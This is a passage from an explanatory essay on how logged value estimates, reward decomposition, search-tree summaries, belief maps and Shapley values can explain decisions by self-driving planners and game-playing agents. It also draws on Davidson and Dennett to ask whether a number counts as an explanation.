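where *N* is the number of road users and each *w* is a weight. *J*<sub>B</sub> is the average risk. *J*<sub>E</sub> measures how unequally the risks are distributed, by averaging the differences between pairs of road users. *J*<sub>M</sub> is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power that brings it into the same range as the other terms. *J*<sub>R</sub> reduces the weight given to people who are responsible for the danger.

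These principles can favour different trajectories even if everyone agrees on the probabilities. In one of Geisslinger's examples, the first option gives one person a 50% chance of a collision with *H* = 1 and leaves a second person safe. The second option gives both people a 50% chance of a collision with *H* = 0.6. *J*<sub>B</sub> favours the first option because its average risk is 0.25, compared with 0.30 for the second. *J*<sub>E</sub> favours the second because both people face the same risk.

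In the lorry example, braking is the better choice under *J*<sub>M</sub> both before and after the correction, because *J*<sub>M</sub> depends only on the harms, 0.05 and 0.3. The weights therefore determine whether a threefold error in *p* changes the decision.

Geisslinger and colleagues use equal weights in their paper. For his thesis, Geisslinger instead took the weights from an online survey. After he removed rushed responses, 247 participants remained, most of them men in their twenties, with a strong bias towards Germany. Their average weights were 53.5% for the lowest average risk, 34.7% for avoiding the greatest harm and 11.7% for equality, but individual answers varied widely. Geisslinger did not ask participants how much risk is acceptable for a faster journey. He set that trade-off by experimenting with the planner, and it can determine the planner's choice just as the ethical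 weights can.

The risk cost excludes property damage and doesn't depend on people's age or gender. The planner has no data on how many people are in a vehicle, so it assigns a single risk value to a full minibus, as it does to a lone cyclist.

Responsibility changes how much a person's risk counts. The term is

$$J_R = \sum_i r_i R_i, \qquad 0 \le r_i < 1$$

where *r*<sub>i</sub> is the road user's share of responsibility. The planner works out which areas each road user can reach physically and legally. If a cyclist could be hit only by leaving that area, for example by running a red light, the cyclist gets some responsibility. Motor vehicles always get a little because their mass endangers others. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the exact values open. They also concede that the planner has too little information to assess responsibility fully, and cite the difference between a careless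 pedestrian and one who runs into the road to escape a pursuer.

The published formulas for this term differ in a way that matters. One preprint of the paper repeats *J*<sub>B</sub> where the text requires *J*<sub>R</sub>, which would make the first and last terms cancel out. In their preprint of July 2022, Geisslinger and colleagues print *J*<sub>R</sub>, but neither preprint divides it by *N* as the thesis does. Without the division, an average is being reduced by a sum. With four road users and *r* = 0.5, the responsible person's contribution to these two terms is

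$$w_B\left(\frac{R}{4} - \frac{R}{2}\right) = -\,w_B\frac{R}{4}$$

These terms would then reward the planner for increasing that person's risk. The thesis introduces the division to prevent this. With the division, the contribution is *w*<sub>B</sub>*R*/8, so extra risk to that person always adds to the cost. An investigator reconstructing a decision would therefore need the formula from the code the car was running, since the paper's formula may differ.

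### What the simulations found

Geisslinger tested several versions of the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some designed to be especially dangerous. He added up *H* for all the collisions. The column for others also includes "vulnerable" road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists.

| What the planner minimises, besides delay and straying from the lane | Harm to own car | Harm to others | Harm to vulnerable | Total harm |
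|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No risk term | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Own risk only | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Average risk | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Inequality of risk | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Greatest possible harm | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Mix with survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |

Total harm falls by almost half if the planner minimises the risk to its own car, the average risk or the mix with survey weights. Minimising inequality reduces total harm by about 29%, and minimising the greatest possible harm, however unlikely, reduces it by only about 3%. Compared with a planner that protects only its own car, the mix with survey weights shifts harm from vulnerable road users to the car. Their totals differ by only 0.33, and a single collision can add as much as 1, so it is hard to tell whether the mix also makes traffic safer overall.

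Wei and Wang (2023), in *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network*, modified the planner and reduced total harm from 22.35 to 18.16 in 2,000 scenarios. But harm to vulnerable road users rose from 3.11 to 3.45, and they suspect the greater weight on overall harm caused this. They changed both the cost function and the prediction network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either change.

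When Geisslinger compared the three principles separately in the simulations, the highest calculated risks were lower for the planner's own car than for other road users, yet the car suffered the most harm. He attributes this mainly to collisions with fixed objects and the edge of the road, which the other road users could not have because they followed preset paths. This also meant that they did not react to the car, so he could not test the responsibility term.

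The selfish and ethical planners usually chose very similar trajectories, and the differences became clear only over many scenarios, so someone watching a single drive would struggle to tell which weights the car was using. A researcher can check this with the published code, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, which saves logs by default and has separate weight settings for the ethical, selfish and standard versions. In February 2023, TUM (2023), the university behind the project, reported that it had validated the algorithm only in simulation and planned to test it on the road with a research vehicle called EDGAR.

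### What companies say about deployed cars

No car from Waymo, Tesla or Wayve is publicly known to choose its path by a survival estimate. The companies publish much less about their planners than the Munich researchers do, so they may use risk estimates they haven't described.

Waymo has given the most detail. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a large model predicts what other road users will do, generates trajectories for the car and produces signals for checking them. A separate onboard layer then checks the trajectories. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that this layer monitors every proposed trajectory and intervenes if one breaks a physical limit or traffic law or risks a collision. The layer resembles the Munich planner's validity levels more than its cost function. Waymo does not say whether the layer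 computes a collision probability or applies a yes-or-no test, and neither post mentions an estimate of injury or survival.

Waymo also has a model called the Critic, which analyses driving in simulations and road logs, flags poor behaviour and provides feedback for training. Waymo describes it as a tool for evaluation and training, not as part of how the car chooses its trajectory on the road. If the Critic gave a drive a bad rating after a crash, the rating would therefore not explain why the car had driven that way.

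Tesla uses an end-to-end network, which learns to turn sensor data directly into driving commands. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, as saying that the earlier system of separate modules was easier to debug, but that "codifying human values was really difficult". The weights in the Munich planner are an attempt to codify human values. Tesla's network learns similar trade-offs in training, so nobody has to write them down.

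*A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, a set of unsigned notes on a talk Elluswamy gave in October 2025, lists the network's outputs as the next steering and acceleration commands. The notes name interpretability and safety guarantees among the main challenges. Wayve also trains a single model for the entire driving task, according to Understanding AI. Such a network may represent danger internally, but it can drive without computing a separate number for the risk of injury.

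In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, argues that relying on a single end-to-end system introduces risks. Waymo has an interest in this argument because it competes with companies that take that approach. Waymo's validation layer doesn't necessarily make the car's choices easier to explain, because a record of the layer's approval would show that a trajectory passed the checks, but not why the car preferred it to others that would also have passed.

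After a crash, an investigator could still calculate the probability of serious injury by putting the logged speeds and estimated masses into a harm model. In Beechey and colleagues' terms, this would be an outside observer's prediction of the outcome. It could help assess how dangerous the chosen path was, but it would not show that the car chose the path because of the injury risk.

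## Methods that turn value estimates into explanations

Researchers have developed several methods for turning an agent's logged value estimates into the sentence that most people want when they ask about a decision. The least demanding method needs only two action values from the log. The more informative ones need records collected while the agent is learning or searching, so after a crash it may be too late to start collecting them.

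### The gap between two action values

Suppose a self-driving car brakes behind an obstacle instead of swerving round it, and its log gives an action value of −6 for braking and −10 for swerving. The simplest contrastive explanation is the difference between the two:

$$\Delta Q(s,a^*,a) = Q(s,a^*) - Q(s,a) = -6 - (-10) = 4$$

An explanation can give the difference between the value estimates of two actions, for example that braking scored 4 more than swerving. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, call this an action counterfactual difference. They compute it only for fully trained agents, because a half-trained agent's value estimates predict returns poorly. This excludes many agents that people would want to investigate.

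The gap of 4 has no unit. If the designer had multiplied every reward by ten, the gap would be 40 and the car would drive the same way, so the gap alone doesn't show whether the decision was close.

Shi and colleagues also average the gap over all available actions, which can make a choice look better than it was. If the car could also have accelerated into the obstacle, with a value of −60, the average over the three actions would be (0 + 4 + 54)/3, or about 19, with almost all of it coming from an action nobody would have suggested.

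Even in familiar units, the difference in value between two actions leaves most of the agent's choice unexplained. In *Explainable Search*, Baier and Kaisers imagine a search-and-rescue robot that reports only that moving left gives it an 11% higher probability of clearing the first floor within ten minutes. They expect its human supervisor to ask why, and what exactly could happen next.

### Turning values into chances of success

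A robot could truthfully explain that it went left because the Q-value of going left was −0.181. Even if that was the highest value available, the number means nothing to someone who doesn't know the reward scale. In *Explainable robotic systems*, Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020) want the robot to say instead that it has a 73.6% probability of reaching its goal if it goes left. They propose three ways to calculate this probability.

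They tested all three on a simulated robot that has to find a table by one of two routes through a set of rooms. In each room, it can take the left door, take the right door or stay. Every room along the way has an exit that ends the attempt. The robot receives a reward of 1 for reaching the table and −1 for leaving through an exit.

The memory-based method counts. It records every action the robot takes in every room, and when an attempt succeeds, it credits each action along the path:

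$$P_s(s,a) = \frac{\text{times the action was part of a successful attempt}}{\text{times the robot took the action}}$$

After 50 attempts, the estimated chances of success from the starting room were 48% for going left, 70% for going right and 64% for staying, so the robot could explain that it went right because that had the best chance of success. Cruz and colleagues treat these counts as the baseline for the other two methods, but the counts include all the robot's early failures. If an action led to success in 20 of its first 50 uses and 45 of its next 50, the estimate is 65%, although the action now succeeds about 90% of the time. The method also needs more memory with every attempt, and it can't handle states such as camera images, which almost never repeat exactly.

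The learning-based method keeps a second table next to the Q-values and updates it after every step:

$$\mathbb{P}(s,a) \leftarrow \mathbb{P}(s,a) + \alpha\big[\varphi + \mathbb{P}(s',a') - \mathbb{P}(s,a)\big]$$

Here α is the learning rate, *s′* and *a′* are the next state and action, and φ is 1 if the robot has just completed the task and 0 otherwise. The update has no discount factor, so a success counts the same however long it takes. This makes the result a probability, but the robot still chooses actions by its discounted Q-values, so the explanation is based on a different quantity from the decision.

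The route with the higher value can have the lower chance of success. Suppose a short route takes two steps and succeeds 90% of the time, while a long one takes six steps and always succeeds. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the rewards above, the short route is worth 0.9 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.72 and the long one 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, so the robot takes the short route. An explanation that cited a higher chance of success would be false. The robot takes the short route because its reward comes sooner and is therefore discounted less.

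The introspection-based method needs no extra records, because it converts the Q-value directly. It assumes that the only reward is a single payment *R* at the end, so that a Q-value is roughly *R* discounted once for each of the *n* steps still to go. Solving for *n* gives an estimated distance to the goal, which Cruz and colleagues then convert into a probability:

$$n \approx \log_\gamma \frac{Q(s,a)}{R}, \qquad \hat{P}_s \approx (1-\sigma)\left(\frac{1}{2}\log_{10}\frac{Q(s,a)}{R} + 1\right)$$

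The parameter σ is the share of moves that randomly end up somewhere other than intended, and the method limits results to the range 0 to 1. Cruz and colleagues chose the shape of the second formula to fit the curves that the other two methods had produced, rather than deriving it from probability theory.

The formula therefore gives a lower success probability the farther a robot is from its goal, even if the robot is certain to reach it. A robot ten steps away gets 77% if the discount factor is 0.9, and 98% if it is 0.99. The formula is also undefined for a negative Q-value when *R* is positive, so it could not convert the −0.181 in the opening example. For the Q-value of 0.744 in a later example, it gives 93.6%, but Cruz and colleagues report 95.8%.

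The formula has one advantage over the learned table. Because it rises with the Q-value, it ranks the actions as the robot does, except that every value below 1% of *R* becomes zero. For the two routes above, with σ at zero, it gives 93% for the short one and 89% for the long one. Both probabilities are wrong, but they explain the robot's choice correctly. The learned table would explain it incorrectly, even though its probabilities would be right.

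In the tests, the converted figures followed the baseline fairly closely. When every move went as intended, their mean squared error was between 0.0065 and 0.0095, which corresponds to a typical error of 8 to 10 percentage points. The learned table was less accurate. When 10% of moves went astray, its mean squared error for moving right was 0.0171, slightly more than the 0.0166 for a control that Cruz and colleagues made by adding noise to the baseline. Some of this error may come from the baseline, since its counts lag behind the robot's current ability.

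A second experiment shows how the conversion can go wrong. A simulated robot arm sorted six objects using camera images, and it used the converted values to explain that grabbing an object gave it a 59% chance of sorting everything, against 38% for moving left. But the arm receives 0.4 for each of the first five objects and 1 for the last, so the conversion's assumption of a single final reward doesn't hold. Cruz and colleagues also describe the network's output as a softmax, a function that forces the values of the four actions to add up to 1, although the total reward can reach 3. A network that had learned nothing and rated all four actions equally would output 0.25 for each. With *R* = 3, which roughly reproduces the published figures, the formula turns 0.25 into a 46% chance of success. The memory-based method doesn't work with images, so there was no baseline to check the probabilities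 against.

### Splitting the total into reasons

A success probability is easier to read than a Q-value but still combines everything into one number. In 2019, Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed splitting the reward into parts instead. As Yau and colleagues describe it, the agent receives a separate reward for each kind of consequence, and the explanation shows which kinds favour one action over another. The total action value is the sum of the parts:

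$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a), \qquad \Delta_c = Q_c(s,a^*) - Q_c(s,a)$$

For the car that braked, the parts might be:

| | Collision | Delay | Comfort | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Braking | −2 | −3 | −1 | −6 |
| Swerving | −7 | −1 | −2 | −10 |
| Advantage of braking | +5 | −2 | +1 | +4 |

The gap of 4 now has a structure that someone can argue with. Braking is worse for delay and better for collision and comfort. With three parts, a user can read the whole row, but an agent with twenty needs a shorter answer. The smallest sufficient set of reasons is the smallest set *M* of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages:

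$$\sum_{c \in M} \Delta_c > \sum_{c:\,\Delta_c < 0} |\Delta_c|$$

The disadvantages of braking total 2. The collision advantage of 5 outweighs them on its own, but the comfort advantage of 1 does not. The explanation is therefore that the car braked because swerving had a much worse collision score, which outweighed the extra delay. The explanation leaves out comfort because the car would have braked without that advantage.

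The idea of a sufficient set goes back to Khan, Poupart and Black, who applied it in 2009 to the future states that a recommended action would lead to. Baier and Kaisers describe the 2009 method as identifying which high-reward or low-reward states a decision could ultimately reach, without detailing how.

All the parts must be calculated for the same policy, the one the car actually follows, which tries to maximise the total. After a swerve, the safest continuation might be to stop and the quickest might be to speed up. If the collision score were calculated as if the car would stop and the delay score as if it would speed up, their sum would describe a drive that could never happen.

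The designer's choice of parts also affects the explanation. Suppose the designer had split collisions into those with pedestrians, cars and fixed objects, dividing the advantage of 5 into 2, 2 and 1. No single reason would then outweigh the delay, and the smallest sufficient set would contain two reasons. The decision and the total would stay the same, but the explanation would sound less clear-cut.

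A score of −7 for collisions also still combines a probability with a penalty, and an error in either carries over into the explanation.

An engineer who has only the total value estimate can't split it into its parts afterwards, and running the agent forward in a simulator would measure the rewards it achieves, not the rewards its value estimates predicted. The Munich planner avoids this problem because its cost function is already a sum of separate terms. Cruz and colleagues object that reward decomposition is meant for specialists rather than ordinary users. Their objection is fair for an agent with abstract reward terms, but a driver should understand "collision" and "delay".

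### Explanations from the search tree

Agents that search before they act have a richer record, a search tree containing the continuations they considered, so an explanation can show what would have happened after each move. In *Towards Explainable MCTS*, Baier and Kaisers (2020) built such explanations for Monte Carlo tree search, the family of sampling-based searches that includes AlphaGo's. They used the board games Connect Four and Breakthrough.

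A tree with thousands of positions is too large to serve as an explanation, so the program reduces it in two steps. It selects a few important moves and positions, then summarises everything below them. When a user asks why it recommends a move, it shows the principal variation with the main alternatives at each step. It then uses templates to turn the statistics into sentences. For example, if the confidence intervals of two replies overlap, the text may state that one seems best but the other could be equally good.

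The summaries use events that a player would recognise, such as the capture of a particular piece or a win on a particular square. For each event, the program reports the share of simulations in which it happened. The designer has to define these events in advance. Baier and Kaisers leave methods for learning them to future work.

A user can also ask why the program didn't recommend some other move. The program then shows two expected lines, one starting with its own move and one with the user's. If the user's move fails because of a strong reply, that reply should appear in the second line. This line is far more useful to a player than a gap of seven percentage points, because the player can set up the position and check it.

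But the refutation appears only if the search has found it and explored it enough. The summary's percentages are shares of the simulations, so they only approximate what will happen on the board. In the earlier Go example, the program searched move B 30 times and found the strong reply only in the last six simulations. If a group of White's stones survived in the first 24 simulations and died in the last six, the summary would show it surviving 80% of the time, although it is lost against the best reply.

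A summary of the search tree will miss the best reason for a move if that reason lies in a branch the program did not explore. In *Explainable Search*, Baier and Kaisers give the example of a chess student who asks why the program suggests such a timid move when there is a queen to capture. The capture may lose so obviously that a search guided by good chess knowledge did not explore it, so the tree does not contain the refutation that would answer the student's question.

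The program for Connect Four and Breakthrough deals with this by searching again. A user can tell it to search a particular move further, and it reports whether the extra search has changed its recommendation. A user who already sees the refutation can supply it by telling the program to assume that the opponent always answers a certain move with a certain reply. The program repeats the search under that assumption and compares the results. These answers help the user judge whether the move was good, but they can't show what led to the original decision because they come from a new search.

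For the same reason, an investigator can't explain a decision by running the program again the next day. Baier and Kaisers point out that two runs of the same search on the same problem may build different trees and even choose different moves. The search samples continuations at random, and the early results affect where it searches next. Suppose two moves are equally good, but the first wins three of its first four simulations and the second wins one of four. The search will then concentrate on the first move and build a detailed plan around it. On another run, the results may be reversed, and the search will build an equally detailed plan around the second move. To explain the original decision, someone has to save the original tree, or at least the random seed, program version and number of simulations needed to rebuild it.

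The ready-made templates are clumsy, but they can only present statistics from the search tree. A language model could put the same statistics into better prose, but it could also add a motive that played no part in the search. A developer would need to test for this, for example by swapping the visit counts and win rates of two moves in the model's input and checking that its explanation changes to match.

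### Belief maps

Many agents don't search, and their Q-values alone don't reveal which future they were built on. Yau and colleagues therefore record that future while the agent is learning. For every state and action, they keep a belief map **H**, which stores how often the agent expects to visit each later state and take each action there. In Q-learning, a standard method for learning action values, the agent updates a Q-value after each step like this:

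$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma\,Q(s',a^*) - Q(s,a)\big]$$

Here *r* is the reward, and *a*\* is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state *s′*. The belief map follows the same rule, with a visit in place of the reward:

$$\mathbf{H}(s,a) \leftarrow \mathbf{H}(s,a) + \alpha\big[\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma\,\mathbf{H}(s',a^*) - \mathbf{H}(s,a)\big]$$

The term **1**<sub>*s,a*</sub> is a map with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. Because both rules learn from the same steps, multiplying each expected visit by its reward and adding up the results gives back the Q-value:

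$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{x,b} \mathbf{H}(s,a)[x,b]\;R(x,b)$$

Yau and colleagues prove that this holds throughout training if the agent stores its values in tables, both tables start at zero, and the reward depends only on the state and action.

Their blackjack experiment shows what the map adds. The agent can hit (take another card) or stick, and the game can end in a win, a draw, a loss or a bust. Suppose a win counts 1, a draw 0, and a loss or bust −1. One agent estimates that hitting has a 50% chance of a win, 10% of a draw, 20% of a loss and 20% of a bust. Another estimates 50% for a win, 10% for a draw, 35% for a loss and 5% for a bust. Both have a Q-value of 0.1 for hitting, but the first agent's estimated chance of going bust is four times as high.

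Yau and colleagues found such a difference when they compared a well-trained agent with one that had learned from a small, fixed set of stored games and tended to stick too early. The second agent's map showed that it stuck early because it overestimated the chance of going bust after a hit. Simulating the game forward would not have revealed this error, since a simulator deals cards with their true probabilities. For a total of 10 against the dealer's 7, the map of a well-trained agent looked sensible. It showed the agent hitting until it reached a high total, with a peak at 20 because so many cards count ten.

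Subtracting one action's map from another's gives a contrastive explanation in terms of places and events. In a game where a taxi must collect a passenger, the maps for the best and second-best actions sometimes showed two routes of equal length. In another case, the second-best action would have left the taxi where it was. The two actions' Q-values could not have distinguished these situations.

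The equation above can also be used to check whether a map is faithful, and Yau and colleagues confirmed numerically that it held in each of their test environments. A map that fails this check can't represent the future behind the Q-value. But a wrong map can still pass, since the two blackjack agents have different expectations that both add up to 0.1. The proof rules out this error for tables, but it doesn't apply to neural networks, because their random starting weights break the initial match between map and value. Yau and colleagues warn that a faulty map could lead people to attribute the wrong intention to an agent and hold the wrong party accountable for an accident.

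The other obstacle is the size of the maps. The taxi game has 500 states and 6 actions, which gives 3,000 combinations of state and action. Each combination needs its own map with 3,000 entries, or 9 million entries in total. Chess and Go have far too many states for this. Yau and colleagues suggest tracking a few concepts instead of every state, so that an agent could explain a chess move by saying that it expects the move to lead to a pinned knight.

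### Dividing a value among pieces or features

A belief map describes where a value leads, while Shapley values describe which parts of the present situation it comes from. If a group of *n* players produces a result *v*, the credit of player *i*, averaged over all orders of arrival, is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

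where *N* is the whole group and *S* is any part of it without player *i*. Beechey and colleagues illustrate the formula with a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties have a majority and none has one alone, so each gets a credit of one third, whatever its size.

*Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) applies SHAP to chess. The pieces are the players, and the result is Stockfish's evaluation, converted to a winning chance with Lichess's formula. The method removes different combinations of pieces and has Stockfish evaluate what is left, much as chess teachers ask students to imagine a position without a certain piece. The kings always stay on the board, and a position with only the two kings counts as 50%.

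In Spinnato's first example, White has two rooks against Black's queen, and the position is even. With three pieces, there are only eight boards to evaluate:

| Pieces besides the kings | White's chance |
|---|---:|
| None | 50% |
| Queen | 1.7% |
| Rook on e3 | 98% |
| Rook on e4 | 98.3% |
| Both rooks | 99.7% |
| Queen and rook on e3 | 28.3% |
| Queen and rook on e4 | 27.7% |
| All three | 50% |

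The rook on e4 adds 48.3 points to the bare kings, 26.0 if only the queen is there, 1.7 if only the other rook is there, and 21.7 if both are. The formula gives the first and last of these a weight of one third and the other two a weight of one sixth:

$$\phi_{e4} = \frac{48.3 + 21.7}{3} + \frac{26.0 + 1.7}{6} \approx 28$$

The other rook also gets about 28 points and the queen −56, so the credits cancel out and leave the position at 50%. The user sees a board with each piece coloured by its credit.

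White would lose 21.7 points if the rook were removed from the actual position. The rook's credit of 28 is higher because it also takes in altered boards, such as one with a lone rook against a bare king. In another of Spinnato's examples, a white pawn receives a credit in Black's favour because it blocks a checkmate that White could give on several of the altered boards. Spinnato acknowledges that such a tactic may not be available in the current game.

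Some of the altered boards are illegal. If removing a piece leaves a king in check when it is the other side's turn, the method gives the move to the opponent instead. If the board is still illegal, the method scores it as 50%. Either step can distort the credits, since the right to move can decide a tactical position, and 50% is far off if one side is winning easily. A full board also has 30 pieces besides the kings, which makes over a billion combinations. Spinnato evaluates at most 10,000 of them for 0.1 seconds each, compared with 5 seconds for the original position, so Stockfish may miss tactics on the altered boards that it finds on the real one.

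The credits reflect some things that players care about. In one endgame, a white rook with open lines gets 56 points, while a black rook hemmed in by pawns is worth only 32 to its side. A material count would rate them equally. However, the credits only explain why Stockfish rates a position highly, not why it chooses one move over another.

Beechey and colleagues apply the same formula to the expected return of their road-sign car. At the second junction, turning the right way gives a return of 9 and turning the wrong way gives −1. A car that couldn't see the sign would turn at random, for an expected return of 4, so the sign as a whole is worth 5. If the car relies only on the arrow, the arrow gets all 5. If either the arrow or the distance alone would be enough for the car to choose the right way, each gets 2.5.

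Shi and colleagues object that dividing up one action's return doesn't explain why the agent preferred it to another action. They therefore divide the gap between the two actions' Q-values among features of the situation. For the car that braked, the gap of 4 might consist of +3 for the wet road, +2 for a cyclist in the next lane and −1 for a car close behind. Reward decomposition divides the same gap by consequences, which might be +5 for collision, −2 for delay and +1 for comfort. The division by features shows what the car reacted to, while the division by consequences shows what it braked to avoid.

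The feature credits add up to the full gap only if the gap is set to zero when the agent sees nothing. Shi and colleagues describe this convention as typical. If braking is better by 1 on average across all the situations this car meets, and the calculation starts from that average, the credits add up to only the remaining 3. The other point comes from the car's general preference for braking and is not credited to any feature of the situation.

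## Whether the number counts as an explanation

Reward decomposition, search summaries and belief maps all supplement an agent's value estimate. People would need them less if the estimate already explained the decision. Philosophers and Go scholars disagree about how much it explains, and the main argument for treating it as an explanation is based on how people explain one another's actions.

### What the agent wanted and what it expected

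When someone flips a switch, we explain it by saying that she wanted light and believed the switch would turn it on. The philosopher Donald Davidson built a theory on this practice in 1963. According to the summary in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* (Speaks, 2004), a person's reason for an action consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. Davidson added that the reason causes the action.

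A value estimate combines similar ingredients:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_o P(o \mid s,a)\,r(o)$$

Here *P* is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent takes action *a*, and *r* is the total reward for that outcome. As in the umbrella example, the probabilities represent the agent's expectations and the rewards represent its goals.

In Davidson's example, the woman also alerts a burglar by turning on the light, although she doesn't know he is there. Her reason explains why she turned on the light, but not why she alerted him. The program that gave up 17 points for a slightly safer win likewise had no reason for losing the points as such, so a spectator will not find one in the log.

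The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to answer the objection that a Go program doesn't want or believe anything. In what he called the intentional stance, we predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it will act rationally, given its beliefs and desires. One of his main examples was a chess computer, whose opponent can predict its replies this way without knowing anything about its circuits. But the stance doesn't help with the strange Go move, because a professional could have predicted it only by already knowing that it was good. The log adds the information the professional lacked, which is the program's estimate of how good each move was.

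People are likely to ask for this kind of explanation anyway. De Graaf and Malle argue that people give artificial agents human traits and will therefore expect explanations in the terms they use for human behaviour. Miller (2017) cites this argument in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Yau and colleagues cite Malle's estimate that about 70% of everyday explanations refer to intentions. However, the intention people have in mind is usually more specific than winning. A Go player who asks what a move is for expects an answer like "to cut off the group on the left".

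### Acting for a reason

Davidson argued that the reason a person acts for must be a cause of the action, mainly because someone can have a reason for an action, perform it, and still have acted for some other reason. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers at the time were convinced that reasons couldn't cause anything, and Davidson was mainly responsible for overturning that consensus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the opposing view, that we explain an action by showing how the agent's reasons made it intelligible.

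If that view were right, a win rate of 62% could explain a move even if the program had chosen it in some other way. Such an explanation might satisfy a spectator, but it would mislead an engineer trying to find out what went wrong. The comparison with human reasons therefore supports counting a number as an explanation only if it helped cause the choice.

Even a causal link isn't quite enough. Davidson imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows he could do this by loosening his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that he lets go. His belief and desire caused him to let go, but he did not choose to.

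Something similar could happen to a Go program that gives a move a 62% chance of winning and keeps refining that estimate until its clock has almost run out. An emergency rule then plays the first legal move on a list, which happens to be the same move. Refining the estimate caused the move by using up the time, but "It played the move because of its 62% chance of winning" would be false. An explanation that cites a value estimate therefore has to include the rule that turned the estimates into the choice.

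### What a pair of numbers can settle

Miller's first finding is that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, and comparing two action values at least addresses that question. The values can also rule out other explanations of the decision. If the program logged 1,000 simulations and a well-searched estimate for the expected move, it considered that move and rated it lower, rather than overlooking it or running out of time.

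The log can also help to test for a misread position. Suppose an operator entered the opponent's last stone one line too far to the left. The program would have chosen a move that was good for the wrong position. An investigator can enter the real position and run the program again. If the estimates are still near 62% and 55%, a misreading is an unlikely explanation, but if the strange move now gets 30%, it is a likely one. A single figure of 62%, with nothing to compare it to, would be much weaker evidence.

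Numbers also show where people and programs disagree. Park (2022), in *How to Make AlphaGo's Children Explainable*, discusses a position from AlphaGo's game against Fan Hui for which DeepMind published the program's statistics. AlphaGo's policy network, which predicts human moves, gave 60% to one move and 35% to an invasion in the bottom right corner. The value network gave the invasion its highest score, 54, while many other moves scored 50. A player who had never seriously considered the invasion would know from these figures which move to study, but not why AlphaGo rated it so highly.

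*The Game Is Not over Yet* (Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, 2020) describes how players use a program's estimates to review their own games. They compare the move they played with the moves the program prefers, and a large difference indicates a mistake. Finding mistakes this way is useful because people can't produce these estimates on their own, but a student may still need a teacher to explain what was wrong with the move.

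### The charge of circularity

When a program logs its value estimates, we have evidence of how it rated a move besides the fact that it played it. The program computed the estimate before moving, and anyone can read it without knowing which move followed. Without such evidence, "The program played the move because it rated it best" would be as empty as "She bought the coat because she preferred it" when our only evidence that she preferred the coat is that she bought it. An observer can make the same mistake with an agent by working out which values would make its behaviour optimal and then citing those values as the reason for the behaviour.

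Davidson faced a similar objection. Critics in the 1950s and early 1960s argued that reasons can't be causes, because a reason has a conceptual connection to the action it explains, whereas a cause and its effect must be distinct events. According to Speaks, Davidson replied that describing a patient's pain as "the event caused by the dentist's drilling" doesn't make the drilling and the pain one event. Whether a causal statement is true depends on the events, but whether it is true by definition depends on how we describe them.

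The same goes for the Go log. "The estimate that made the program play A made it play A" is true by definition, but "The program played A because it gave A 62% and B 55%" would be refuted if we swapped the two estimates and the program still played A. Even the general claim that a program plays its highest-rated move isn't circular, because it can be false. In the earlier example, the program chose a move with 820 visits and a win rate of 62% over one with 30 visits and 64%.

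Still, the charge points to a real weakness. Saying that an action appealed to someone explains little unless we also say what was appealing about it. For a Go program, the appeal of a move is always its chance of winning, which the questioner presumably knew. Only the size of the figures is new information. If the log shows 62.0% for the strange move and 61.9% for the expected one, the program rated them almost equally, whereas 62% and 20% would mean it rated the expected move as a blunder.

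We can measure how much such figures explain using the philosopher James Woodward's idea, which Watson and Floridi adopt, that a successful causal explanation accurately answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different. If a program simply plays the move with the highest win rate, we can infer from the two win rates that it would have played the expected move if that move had been at 63%. We can't infer from them what it would have played if one more black stone had stood on the left, or if its opponent had been weaker.

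By this standard, explanation is a matter of degree, and a number explains more when it is broken into parts. In the lorry example, recording collision probability and harm separately also shows how large an error in either would have reversed the choice. The weakness behind the circularity charge therefore mostly affects totals recorded without their parts.

### Two plans with the same value

A number can cause a choice and still not reveal what the agent was trying to bring about. Yau and colleagues turned this complaint into a theorem. It states that if a decision problem has more than one optimal policy, nobody can produce a post-hoc interpretation of the agent, because of what they call value ambiguity. By an interpretation they mean an account of which future the agent expected. In their example of the two branches, the agent goes up or down twice and receives these rewards:

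| First step | Second step | Reward |
|---|---|---:|
| Up | Up | 2 |
| Up | Down | 1 |
| Down | Up | 1 |
| Down | Down | 2 |

The value at the start is 2 whether the agent plans to go up twice or down twice, so it does not reveal which plan the agent has. Yau and colleagues point out that training a second model to predict the plan from the behaviour of earlier agents with similar values does not solve this, because those agents may have been following the other plan.

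The proof depends on the tie. If going up twice gave a total reward of 2.1, there would be only one optimal plan, and anyone who knew the rewards could infer it from a value of 2.1. Ties are common in Go under perfect play, since a player in a winning position often has several winning moves, all worth exactly 1. A driving planner that adds up finely graded penalties will rarely produce a tie.

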